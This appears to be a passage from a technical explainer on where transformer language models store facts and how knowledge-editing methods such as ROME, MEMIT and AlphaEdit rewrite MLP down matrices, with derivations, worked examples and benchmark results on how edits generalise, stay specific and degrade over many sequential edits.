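Freezing the MLPs ruined memorisation and left retrieval intact, while fixing the attention pattern did roughly the opposite. This is the clearest evidence that MLPs store facts and attention moves them, and it comes from controlled training instead of interventions on a finished model. Freezing the MLPs also halved the number of trainable parameters, which explains only part of the loss of memorisation, because the number of bits stored per trained parameter fell by more than half too.

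The division still isn't complete. A model with frozen MLPs memorised 19% of the pairs, compared with 0.2% for guessing, so its other weights, which include the embeddings as well as the attention matrices, must have stored a good deal. Freezing W_Q and W_K removed only 8% of the trainable parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLPs collaborate on memorisation. Their memorisation models had fewer than a million parameters, and random pairs lack the regularities that real facts share, such as all capitals being cities.

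*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on trained models that bypassed attention in chosen layers and left the MLPs intact. The results implicate attention in the deeper layers, rather than the MLPs, as the main source of memorisation. But bypassing attention also cuts those layers off from the earlier text, so a model could fail to reproduce a memorised passage because it can't use the prompt that should trigger it.

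### Any matrix can be an associative memory

Theory gives no reason why only MLPs should store facts. Let s_i be a unit vector for subject i and o_i a vector for the correct answer. The matrix

W = o_1 s_1ᵀ + o_2 s_2ᵀ + … + o_N s_Nᵀ

stores all N associations. If you give it subject j, it returns

W s_j = o_j + Σ_{i≠j} (s_i · s_j) o_i

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from the other subjects. If the overlaps s_i · s_j are small, o_j can still get the highest score. The matrix can therefore store more associations than it has dimensions, as with features in superposition.

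*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that a d × d matrix can store on the order of d² associations, ignoring logarithmic factors. An ungated MLP with m neurons can store on the order of md. In both cases, capacity is nearly proportional to the number of parameters, as it was in training experiments that required 99% accuracy. Both the value matrices and the MLP of a small transformer can therefore store facts.

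Other results confirm that attention can memorise without an MLP. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that, under some assumptions about the data, the number of examples a single attention layer can memorise grows at least in proportion to its number of heads. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) reports that accuracy rose linearly with parameters in attention-only models, but not in comparable models with an MLP.

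If capacity depends mainly on parameters, MLPs may hold more facts simply because they are larger. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's MLP has about eight times as many parameters as W_V and W_O together.

The architecture also allows recall in more than one direction. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a simple construction of an MLP, with three neurons for each pair of subject and answer, that can return the subject, the relation or the answer when given the other two. Models that recall a fact only from subject to answer probably do so because of how they were trained.

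### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Their method, ROME, writes a new fact into that layer's down matrix, and they treated its success as support for their account of where facts are stored. This reasoning assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested that assumption fact by fact.

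They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one through the MLP layers. Many had their largest effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit. The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers. They scored each edit as

(new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

so that 1 means the model had become certain of the false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should score higher at layers with a larger tracing effect.

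Larger tracing effects did not predict higher edit scores. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from edits failing at the last layer tested, since average scores were above 96% at every other layer. Nearly all other edits succeeded, so there was little left for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left similar subjects alone. The results also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different way of locating facts.

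They next tried to make the editing task resemble causal tracing more closely:

| Task | Subject | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the noisy run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the correct answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the correct answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make the correct answer more likely |

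They tested these with four editing methods, two of which could change five layers at once. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, at about 3%, but this task has little practical use because its input is deliberately damaged. Even for this task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

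Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit to another layer can override the original. The residual stream sums the layers' outputs, so if several MLPs together add 5 to the logit of "Seattle", an edited layer that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" can make the model predict "Paris" without any change to those MLPs.

Given these results, we can't conclude that a layer is the best one to edit just because a fact traces to it, or that a layer held a fact just because editing that layer worked. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence for Meng and colleagues' account of storage.

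Hase and colleagues stress that the tracing results still stand, because tracing addresses a different question, namely which activations carry the information. The study provides little evidence about MLPs versus attention, since it compared tracing and editing only in MLP layers. Tracing may still help in choosing the token position, because ROME works better on average when it targets the last subject token, though nobody had checked whether this holds for individual facts.

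Hase and colleagues conclude more broadly that understanding a mechanism better may not always show how to change it. Niu and colleagues accept the evidence but reject this conclusion. They argue that existing editing methods fall short because they change only MLP weights, while recall involves a whole circuit that includes attention, so a fuller account of the mechanism could still lead to better edits.

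## Why do knowledge editors rewrite the down matrix, and how?

To change a fact, an editor has to change what some layer adds to the residual stream when the model reads the subject's name. The down matrix is the easiest place to do this, because it is the last step before the stream and it is linear. It turns the neurons' activations (the memory key k) into the memory value that the layer adds to the stream. If k stays fixed, the editor can get a new output v by solving Ŵk = v for the edited down matrix Ŵ. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and a short formula gives the one that least changes the outputs for other inputs.

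The gate and up matrices are harder to solve for. A change to a gate row passes through SiLU, so doubling the change doesn't double its effect. A change to an up row has a different effect on every token, because the neuron multiplies it by a SiLU output that depends on the token. In both cases the change also passes through the down matrix before it reaches the stream.

Attention's W_O is also linear and writes directly to the stream, so linearity alone doesn't explain why editors choose the down matrix. They also rely on evidence about where recall happens. Causal tracing suggests that it happens in MLPs at the subject's last token. The method's value for choosing a layer is disputed, but direct tests support the same general region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried several token positions and layer ranges. Early-to-middle MLPs at the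 subject's last token worked best, even though masked diffusion models can also see the words after the subject.

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the attention matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V in a late layer of GPT-2 XL to insert the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model repeated the claim when given the training prompt, but it still described a symbol of France when asked what the Eiffel Tower is. This is weak evidence against editing attention in general, because the experiment also differed from their down-matrix edit in layer and editing method.

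### How ROME chooses a key and a value

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in February 2022, replaces one fact by changing one down matrix. In GPT-2 XL, they edited the one in layer 18 of 48.

ROME first computes a memory key for the subject. It runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, records the activations entering the down matrix at the last token of the name, and averages them. Averaging over several texts makes the key less dependent on any one context.

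GPT-2 XL has no gate matrix. In a gated MLP, the memory key is the product of the gate and up branches:

k = SiLU(W_gate x̂′) ⊙ W_up x̂′

*MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the down matrix still maps this key linearly to the output, so the same editing formulas apply.

Next, ROME searches for a memory value. It freezes all the weights and uses gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output vector at the subject's last token until the model gives the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle's city. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the subject as the same kind of thing.

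The second term doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The formula therefore handles only the last step. The value comes from a search, so researchers can use ROME without knowing how the model represents "Paris" as a location.

A value also works only in situations like those the search covered. Masked diffusion models can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. Park and Jo found that when the search used only a completely blank answer, edits with multi-token answers often failed. Including partly filled answers in the search restored much of the performance.

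### Deriving the ROME update

Write W for the down matrix and Δ for the change to it, so Ŵ = W + Δ. Let K hold the keys that the matrix receives in ordinary text, one per column, and let C = KKᵀ. ROME looks for the Δ that gives the new output exactly while changing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible:

minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk = v − Wk

You can solve this one row at a time. A row δ of Δ causes a disturbance of ‖δᵀK‖² = δᵀCδ, and it must satisfy δ · k = r, where r is the matching entry of v − Wk. At the minimum, the gradient of the disturbance, 2Cδ, has to be a multiple of k. Otherwise you could move δ in a direction that lowers the disturbance without changing δ · k. So δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the condition δ · k = r determines which multiple. Stacking the rows gives

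Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

This rank-one matrix reads along C⁻¹k and writes along v − Wk, the new output minus the old one. Meng and colleagues derive the same formula slightly differently, by assuming that training has already made W the best least-squares fit to the associations it stores.

Nobody has a list of every key that matters, so knowledge editors estimate C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Only the relative sizes of C's entries affect the edit, because a constant factor cancels.

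For a small example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with

C = [2 0; 0 1],  k = (1, 1),  v = (1, 3)

The first direction is more common in ordinary text, as its larger entry in C shows. The current output is Wk = (1, 1), so the edit has to add (0, 2). Since C⁻¹k = (0.5, 1) and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1.5,

Δ = (0, 2)(0.5, 1)ᵀ / 1.5 = [0 0; 0.667 1.333]

The second row of the edited matrix is (0.667, 2.333), and the output for k is exactly (1, 3). The edit shifts the output for the key (1, 0), which lies along the more common direction, by 0.667, half as much as the 1.333 shift for (0, 1). Splitting the change to the row equally, as (1, 1), would also give the right output for k, but the total disturbance δᵀCδ would be 3 instead of 2.67.

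More generally, the edit shifts the output for any other key k′ by

(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k · k′) / (C⁻¹k · k)

A subject whose key resembles the edited subject's therefore receives part of the same change. If the fraction is 0.3 for another Seattle landmark, the MLP's output for that landmark moves 30% of the way towards the new value.

### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues built a dataset of 21,919 false facts, called CounterFact, to test edits. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The three standard measures use different prompts:

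| Measure | Example prompt | Counts as a success if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow is more likely than Ankara |
| Generalisation | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow is more likely than Ankara |
| Specificity | Agricultural Bank is headquartered in | Ankara is more likely than Glasgow |

Efficacy tests the prompt used for the edit, generalisation tests paraphrases of it, and specificity tests other subjects for which the old answer is correct. Papers often report the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. They may also measure fluency, which drops when the model's text becomes repetitive, and consistency, which compares that text with reference articles.

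The success criterion is lenient. If Glasgow has a probability of 2% and Ankara 1%, the edit counts as a success, although the model would probably write something else. Park and Jo instead score what the model generates.

On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, the new answer has to be the model's top prediction. However, the dataset's specificity test uses randomly chosen unrelated facts, which edits rarely affect. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on this test, and every method that Meng and colleagues tried scored between 23% and 25%.

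Their first CounterFact results for GPT-2 XL cover 7,500 edits, each made separately. All numbers are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME lowered specificity by 2.7 points from the unedited model's 78.1%. Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed on paraphrases. Although ROME scored 96.4% on paraphrases, its margin was smaller there. The new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 62.7 points on paraphrases, compared with 97.9 points on the edit prompts.

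Some edits also changed what the model wrote about related topics. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They found the ROME text more often consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

### MEMIT edits thousands of facts together

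ROME handles one fact at a time, and applying it repeatedly causes damage. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT in October 2022 to insert many facts at once. Let the columns of K₁ be the memory keys of the new facts and the columns of V₁ their memory values. MEMIT drops the exact constraint and minimises the sum of two errors:

‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

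K₀ stands for the keys of existing associations. Let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the changes that the new facts require, and let C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

ΔC₀ + (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ = 0

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In practice, C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a constant λ, typically 15,000. Unlike in ROME, the constant affects the edit because it sets how strongly MEMIT protects old associations.

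Applying this formula to the same small example, with C₀ = [2 0; 0 1], changes the second row by (0.4, 0.8) instead of (0.667, 1.333). The direction is the same, but the output for k is (1, 2.2) instead of (1, 3). The edit achieves only 60% of the requested change because the formula also limits how much it disturbs other keys. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" suggests that ROME generalises better than MEMIT for small numbers of edits because MEMIT doesn't fit each edit exactly.

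MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers to keep the individual changes small. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector to add to the residual stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token, that makes the model give the new answer.
2. MEMIT asks layer 3 to supply one-sixth of that vector and uses the formula to update its down matrix.
3. It runs the model again, because the change in layer 3 alters the keys in later layers, and measures how much of the vector is still missing.
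4. It asks layer 4 for one-fifth of what is missing, then layer 5 for a quarter of what is missing after that, and so on. Layer 8 has to supply all of the remainder.

If every layer supplied exactly what MEMIT asked for, the six contributions would be equal.

The next table gives results for 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J. ROME made its edits one after another.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
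|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores were close to what guessing between two answers would give. It had worked well up to 10 edits and started to deteriorate at 32. MEMIT also worked in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with scores of 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make the 10,000 edits in GPT-J. Fine-tuning took about half an hour but left the model producing badly repetitive text.

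ROME and MEMIT use a key that depends on the subject but not on the question. A decoder-only model processes "Space Needle" before "is in the city of", so every fact about the Space Needle shares the same key. The new value therefore has to change answers about its location without changing answers about anything else.

An edit often affects other facts about the same subject too. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models edited with MEMIT on a different property of the edited subject. In 70–75% of cases, the models ranked the edit's new answer above the correct one. This happened in only 18–21% of cases when the question was about the same property of a different subject. CounterFact's specificity test covers only errors about different subjects, so it misses the more common errors about the edited subject.

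### AlphaEdit protects a set of keys

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by allowing only changes that leave the matrix's outputs the same for a sample of old keys.

They collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia facts as the columns of K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is perpendicular to every key in the sample. If the columns of U are these eigenvectors, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in their directions, and PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit multiplies every update by P, so

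(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Since the projection already protects K₀, the objective no longer needs a term for it:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term fits the new facts. The second keeps the update small, and the third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are in K_p. The update has a closed formula here too:

ΔP = R K₁ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹

Suppose (1, 0) is the protected key in the small example. Then P = [0 0; 0 1], so the update can change only the second column of W. Without the penalty on size, the second row becomes (0, 3). The output for k is again exactly (1, 3), and the output for (1, 0) doesn't change. The error for (0, 1) is 2, compared with 1.333 under ROME, because the whole change must be made along the unprotected direction.

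With the penalty included, the second row becomes (0, 2), and the edit makes only half of the requested change. The shortfall is smaller when the unprotected part of the key is longer. If that part's squared length were 9 instead of 1, the edit would make 90% of the change.

In real models, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any below 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate even for the sampled keys. The effects of the cutoff and the size penalty also depend on how each neuron's scale is split between its up row and its down column, which is arbitrary. A larger up row makes the neuron's entry in every key larger, which can push an eigenvalue over the cutoff. The ROME and MEMIT formulas don't have this problem, because C changes to compensate exactly.

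Fang and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on generalisation and 67.9% on specificity, while MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. The difference was smaller in GPT-J, where MEMIT already scored above 95% on efficacy and generalisation. On specificity there, AlphaEdit scored 75.5% and MEMIT 63.6%.

Unedited Llama 3 8B scored 89.5% on specificity, so AlphaEdit still lowered its score by more than 21 points. The protection applies only to directions that the sampled keys use, and the prompts about other subjects must have produced keys with components outside those directions. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) closely reproduced these three scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They point out that the guarantee covers a fixed sample of knowledge and assumes that the editor has found the right key for the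 subject.

### Does it help to involve attention?

In MEMIT, the search adds a vector to the residual stream, which contains contributions from both attention and MLPs. MEMIT then edits only the down matrices to produce that vector. Li, Li and colleagues argue in *PMET* (August 2023) that this gives the MLP information it doesn't need to store.

PMET's search instead adjusts two vectors in the last edited layer, one added to the attention output and one to the MLP output. It uses only the MLP's vector as the target for the down matrices. PMET also assigns earlier layers a larger share of the missing vector than MEMIT does. With six layers to edit, it assigns the first layer 1/√6 of the vector, or 41%, compared with 17% in MEMIT.

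Li and colleagues then tested each choice with 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J:

| Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| No attention vector in the search | 98.9 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Also editing W_O | 99.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| Equal shares, as in MEMIT | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

PMET generalised better than MEMIT (92.8% against 88.6%) but was less specific (71.4% against 73.7%). Much of its generalisation comes from the larger shares, since with equal shares its generalisation fell well below MEMIT's. Including attention in the search improved generalisation at 10,000 edits but slightly reduced it at 1,000 and 5,623 edits.

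The same formula can edit W_O, with the heads' averaged values as the key. Editing W_O this way raised generalisation by 0.7 points and lowered specificity by 2.8. Li and colleagues conclude that attention mostly holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, and a small number of facts. The scores support not editing W_O in this method, but they don't measure how many facts W_O holds, because an edit can succeed in a matrix that didn't store the original fact.

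### Optimising the weights end to end

Methods that spread an edit over several layers don't fully reach their targets. *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) measured this shortfall for AlphaEdit in Llama 3 8B, where the method edits layers 4 to 8. After all five updates, about a third of the required change in the residual stream was still missing.

One cause is AlphaEdit's size penalty, which halved the change in the small example. In Llama, each layer also supplied only about half of the change assigned to it. That loss alone would leave about 25% of the total change missing after five layers. Chen and colleagues found that later layers also weaken and distort what earlier ones add, which probably accounts for much of the remaining shortfall. Scaling up all the updates doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers specificity as it raises efficacy and generalisation.

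Their method, DOW-KE, starts from the fact that the MEMIT and AlphaEdit updates both have the form

Δ = R B

B depends only on the keys and the statistics used to protect old knowledge, so it determines which inputs the update responds to. R contains the vectors that the update writes. DOW-KE keeps B fixed but replaces R with a matrix of trainable numbers in each edited layer. It then runs the full model with all the updates applied, measures how likely the new answers are, and uses gradient descent to adjust these matrices together. It therefore needs no target for the residual stream, and anything lost between layers affects the likelihood it optimises.

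This gives up the closed formula that made the down matrix attractive. Linearity is still useful, because if B maps a protected key to zero, the update leaves the output for that key unchanged whatever the free numbers are. DOW-KE also restricts what the updates can write, to keep them away from directions the MLP commonly uses for unrelated text.

For 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, DOW-KE scored 99.9% on efficacy, 96.6% on generalisation and 78.9% on specificity. Its specificity was 11 points higher than AlphaEdit's, but most of that difference comes from a broader rule for choosing which directions to protect, as a comparison of different versions shows:

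| Version | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit with the broader protection rule | 90.1 | 77.6 |
| End-to-end optimisation, with the update scaled by 1.2 | 95.6 | 77.9 |
| End-to-end optimisation with protection built in | 95.6 | 80.2 |
| Full DOW-KE | 96.6 | 78.9 |

Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of end-to-end optimisation, because their specificity is almost equal. Generalisation is 5.5 points higher with end-to-end optimisation, which is good evidence that it helps.

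Across three models and two datasets, DOW-KE had the best combined score in five of the six cases. On GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, it scored 87.7, behind the 89.5 of BLUE, which sets separate targets for the first and last edited layers. Chen and colleagues took most of the competing scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods, so small differences may not mean much.

DOW-KE doesn't remove the trade-off between generalisation and specificity either. When Chen and colleagues protected more directions in Llama 3 8B, specificity rose from 71.6% to 84.6%, while generalisation fell from 97.5% to 94.7%.

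## How well do edits to the down matrix hold up?

A single edit to the down matrix usually makes a model give the new answer, though less reliably than published scores suggest. If you make thousands of edits one after another, most methods eventually undo the earlier edits and damage the model, but some methods from 2026 allow many more edits before this happens. A model's ability to reason with a new fact depends heavily on whether it writes out the intermediate steps.

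### Scoring with the answer supplied

Many editing papers score answers by teacher forcing. The evaluator gives the model the question and the correct answer, then checks whether the model would have predicted each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it. Suppose the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the new answer is "Horacio Coppola", and each name is one token. A model that would have answered "Juan Pérez" on its own gets the first token wrong. But the evaluator then supplies "Horacio" and the model predicts "Coppola", so it scores 50% even though its own answer would have been wrong.

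In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, one edit at a time, and then let them answer freely. Six methods averaged 38.5% accuracy on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. The average understates how well down-matrix editing worked, because ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while a method that stores edits outside the original weights scored 1.2%.

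They also changed the scoring one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Task instructions added | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Free generation, cut off at the answer's length | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Judge model grades the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
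| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Teacher forcing accounts for only 8 points of ROME's 43-point drop and 12 points of MEMIT's 44. The largest part of each drop comes from letting the model end its own output. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

Whether an edit appears to hold up also depends on how the test is worded. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, inserted facts into GPT-2 XL as answers to questions. When they tested the same facts with sentences to complete, the model failed about 70% of the time. This fits how editors choose the memory value, since they search for a vector that produces the answer after particular prompts.

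Evaluation is slowly shifting from teacher forcing to free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure, while *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing for its main results and checks 500 cases with free generation.

### Why edits wear out

Every edit also slightly changes the output for other subjects whose memory keys overlap with the edited subject's key. Suppose each later edit adds 1% of its change to the output for an earlier subject. After 1,000 edits, the total disturbance is about a third of the size of one edit's change if the changes point in unrelated directions, and ten times the size of one edit's change if they all point the same way.

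When a method edits several layers, each new edit alters the memory keys in later layers, so earlier edits there may no longer match them. ROME avoids this because it edits only one layer, and a layer's keys don't depend on its own down matrix.

Editing also tends to increase the matrix's norm. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrices in GPT-2 XL rose under all four methods tested, while the norms of the other matrices stayed constant. A down matrix with a larger norm can add larger vectors to the stream. Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, so an oversized vector shrinks everything else they receive.

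In 2024, Gupta and colleagues edited CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. At first the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then a single further edit could erase nearly all the earlier ones, make the model fail those tasks, and leave it impossible to edit further. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME and after about 1,400 in the main MEMIT run. With both methods, the edited weights drifted gradually from their original values and then jumped.

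Some ROME edits broke a previously unedited model, and these edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. The cause appears to be an inconsistency in how ROME's original code computed memory keys. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, but after 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT still answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly.

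### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

AlphaEdit protects a sample of old keys and accounts for earlier edits. Its original tests went up to 3,000 edits. In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan extended the tests to 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table shows efficacy.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
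| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Guessing between the old answer and the new one would give a score near 50%. But it is strange that all four models scored 48–49% at 5,000 edits and that GPT-J then recovered almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether the recovery is real or an error in the evaluation, so the results at 5,000 edits need repeating.

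The evidence for lost ability is stronger, because ability was measured after every 1,000 edits. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. GPT-J lost ability more gradually.

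AlphaEdit also worked in Qwen 2.5 3B, where efficacy was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, but it reached only 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which could rescale the edit's change. AlphaEdit's apparent failure in Phi-3 is weak evidence against the method, because the unedited model already scored near chance on the same test.

### Making sequential edits match one batch

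Batch size matters because 2,000 edits in batches of 100 require only 20 updates. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time in Llama 3 8B Instruct, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked.

They explain the difference by proving limits on how large the edited matrix can become:

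- **MEMIT ignores earlier edits.** Each update can add the same maximum amount to the norm, so the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits.
- **AlphaEdit includes the keys of earlier edits in the matrix it inverts.** That matrix grows with every edit, so update number t can be only about 1/t as large as the first. The total grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about 9.8 after 10,000 edits.
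- **A single batch has a fixed limit**, because each new fact adds to the required change and to the matrix that restrains it.

Their new method reproduces the batch solution one edit at a time. For each new fact, it uses the original model to find the key and the required change, then subtracts whatever earlier edits already add for that key. The table shows results for its MEMIT version in Qwen3-8B on CounterFact. "Success" means the new answer is the model's top prediction, a stricter measure than efficacy.

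| Edits | Success | Paraphrases | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

This is good evidence that 10,000 separate edits don't necessarily ruin a model. However, about half of the edits fail on paraphrases. Locality, which measures whether the model still gives its original answers to unrelated prompts, is very low from the start. This may be partly due to the test, because *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that even an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct scored below 40% on one measure of CounterFact specificity.

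The proven match with batch editing is exact only if the edited layers don't affect one another's keys, which isn't true of standard MEMIT. The norm of the first edited layer still rose by about a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

Other methods also limit growth or protect important directions. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that stopping the search for memory values early and penalising growth in the norm allowed 10,000 sequential edits without a loss on other tasks. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) protects the strongest singular directions of the original matrix and tests up to 20,000 edits in Llama 3. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several methods that stay stable over long sequences of edits use the same normalisation step.

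Standard tests can also miss damage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, added random noise to prompt embeddings and compared the model's final hidden vectors before and after editing. In GPT-2 XL edited with AlphaEdit, the average cosine similarity was 0.68, although CounterFact specificity had fallen only from 78.7% to 70.1%. The low similarity suggests possible damage, but it doesn't measure how many facts were lost, because a changed vector doesn't always change the answer.

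### Long passages

Most editing tests use short facts, but a correction may need a whole paragraph. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, split each passage into chunks and edit the down matrix at one token per chunk. They choose tokens with unusual memory keys because these are cheaper to edit. If r is the change in output that an edit requires, the least possible disturbance to ordinary outputs is

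‖r‖² / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

where C again describes the keys in ordinary text. In the small ROME example, this gives 4 / 1.5 = 2.67, the same disturbance as before. Keys that point in rare directions have a larger denominator and so cause less disturbance.

The models were given 500 edits, one at a time, and their answers were compared with the target passages. The table shows scores for similarity of meaning (BERTScore) and overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) on one benchmark, UnKEBench.

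| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 2.0 / 1.2 | 8.4 / 16.9 |
| AnyEdit, designed for long text | 11.6 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 15.9 |
| MOSE, designed for sequential edits | 62.4 / 31.8 | 75.1 / 31.7 |
| ManiEdit | 76.2 / 37.3 | 76.6 / 39.4 |

Qwen edited with ManiEdit stayed within about one percentage point of the unedited model's accuracy on three language tasks. With AnyEdit, accuracy fell to almost zero within 100 edits, and with MOSE it did so by 500. ManiEdit's scores for wording are below 40, so the edited models mostly convey a passage's content without reproducing its wording. A test of 500 passages is also much shorter than one of 10,000 facts.

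### Can the model reason with a new fact?

Suppose someone edits a model to change a country's president from Ana to Boris, and the model already stores the fact that Boris is married to Clara. You then ask the model to complete "The spouse of the president of [country] is".

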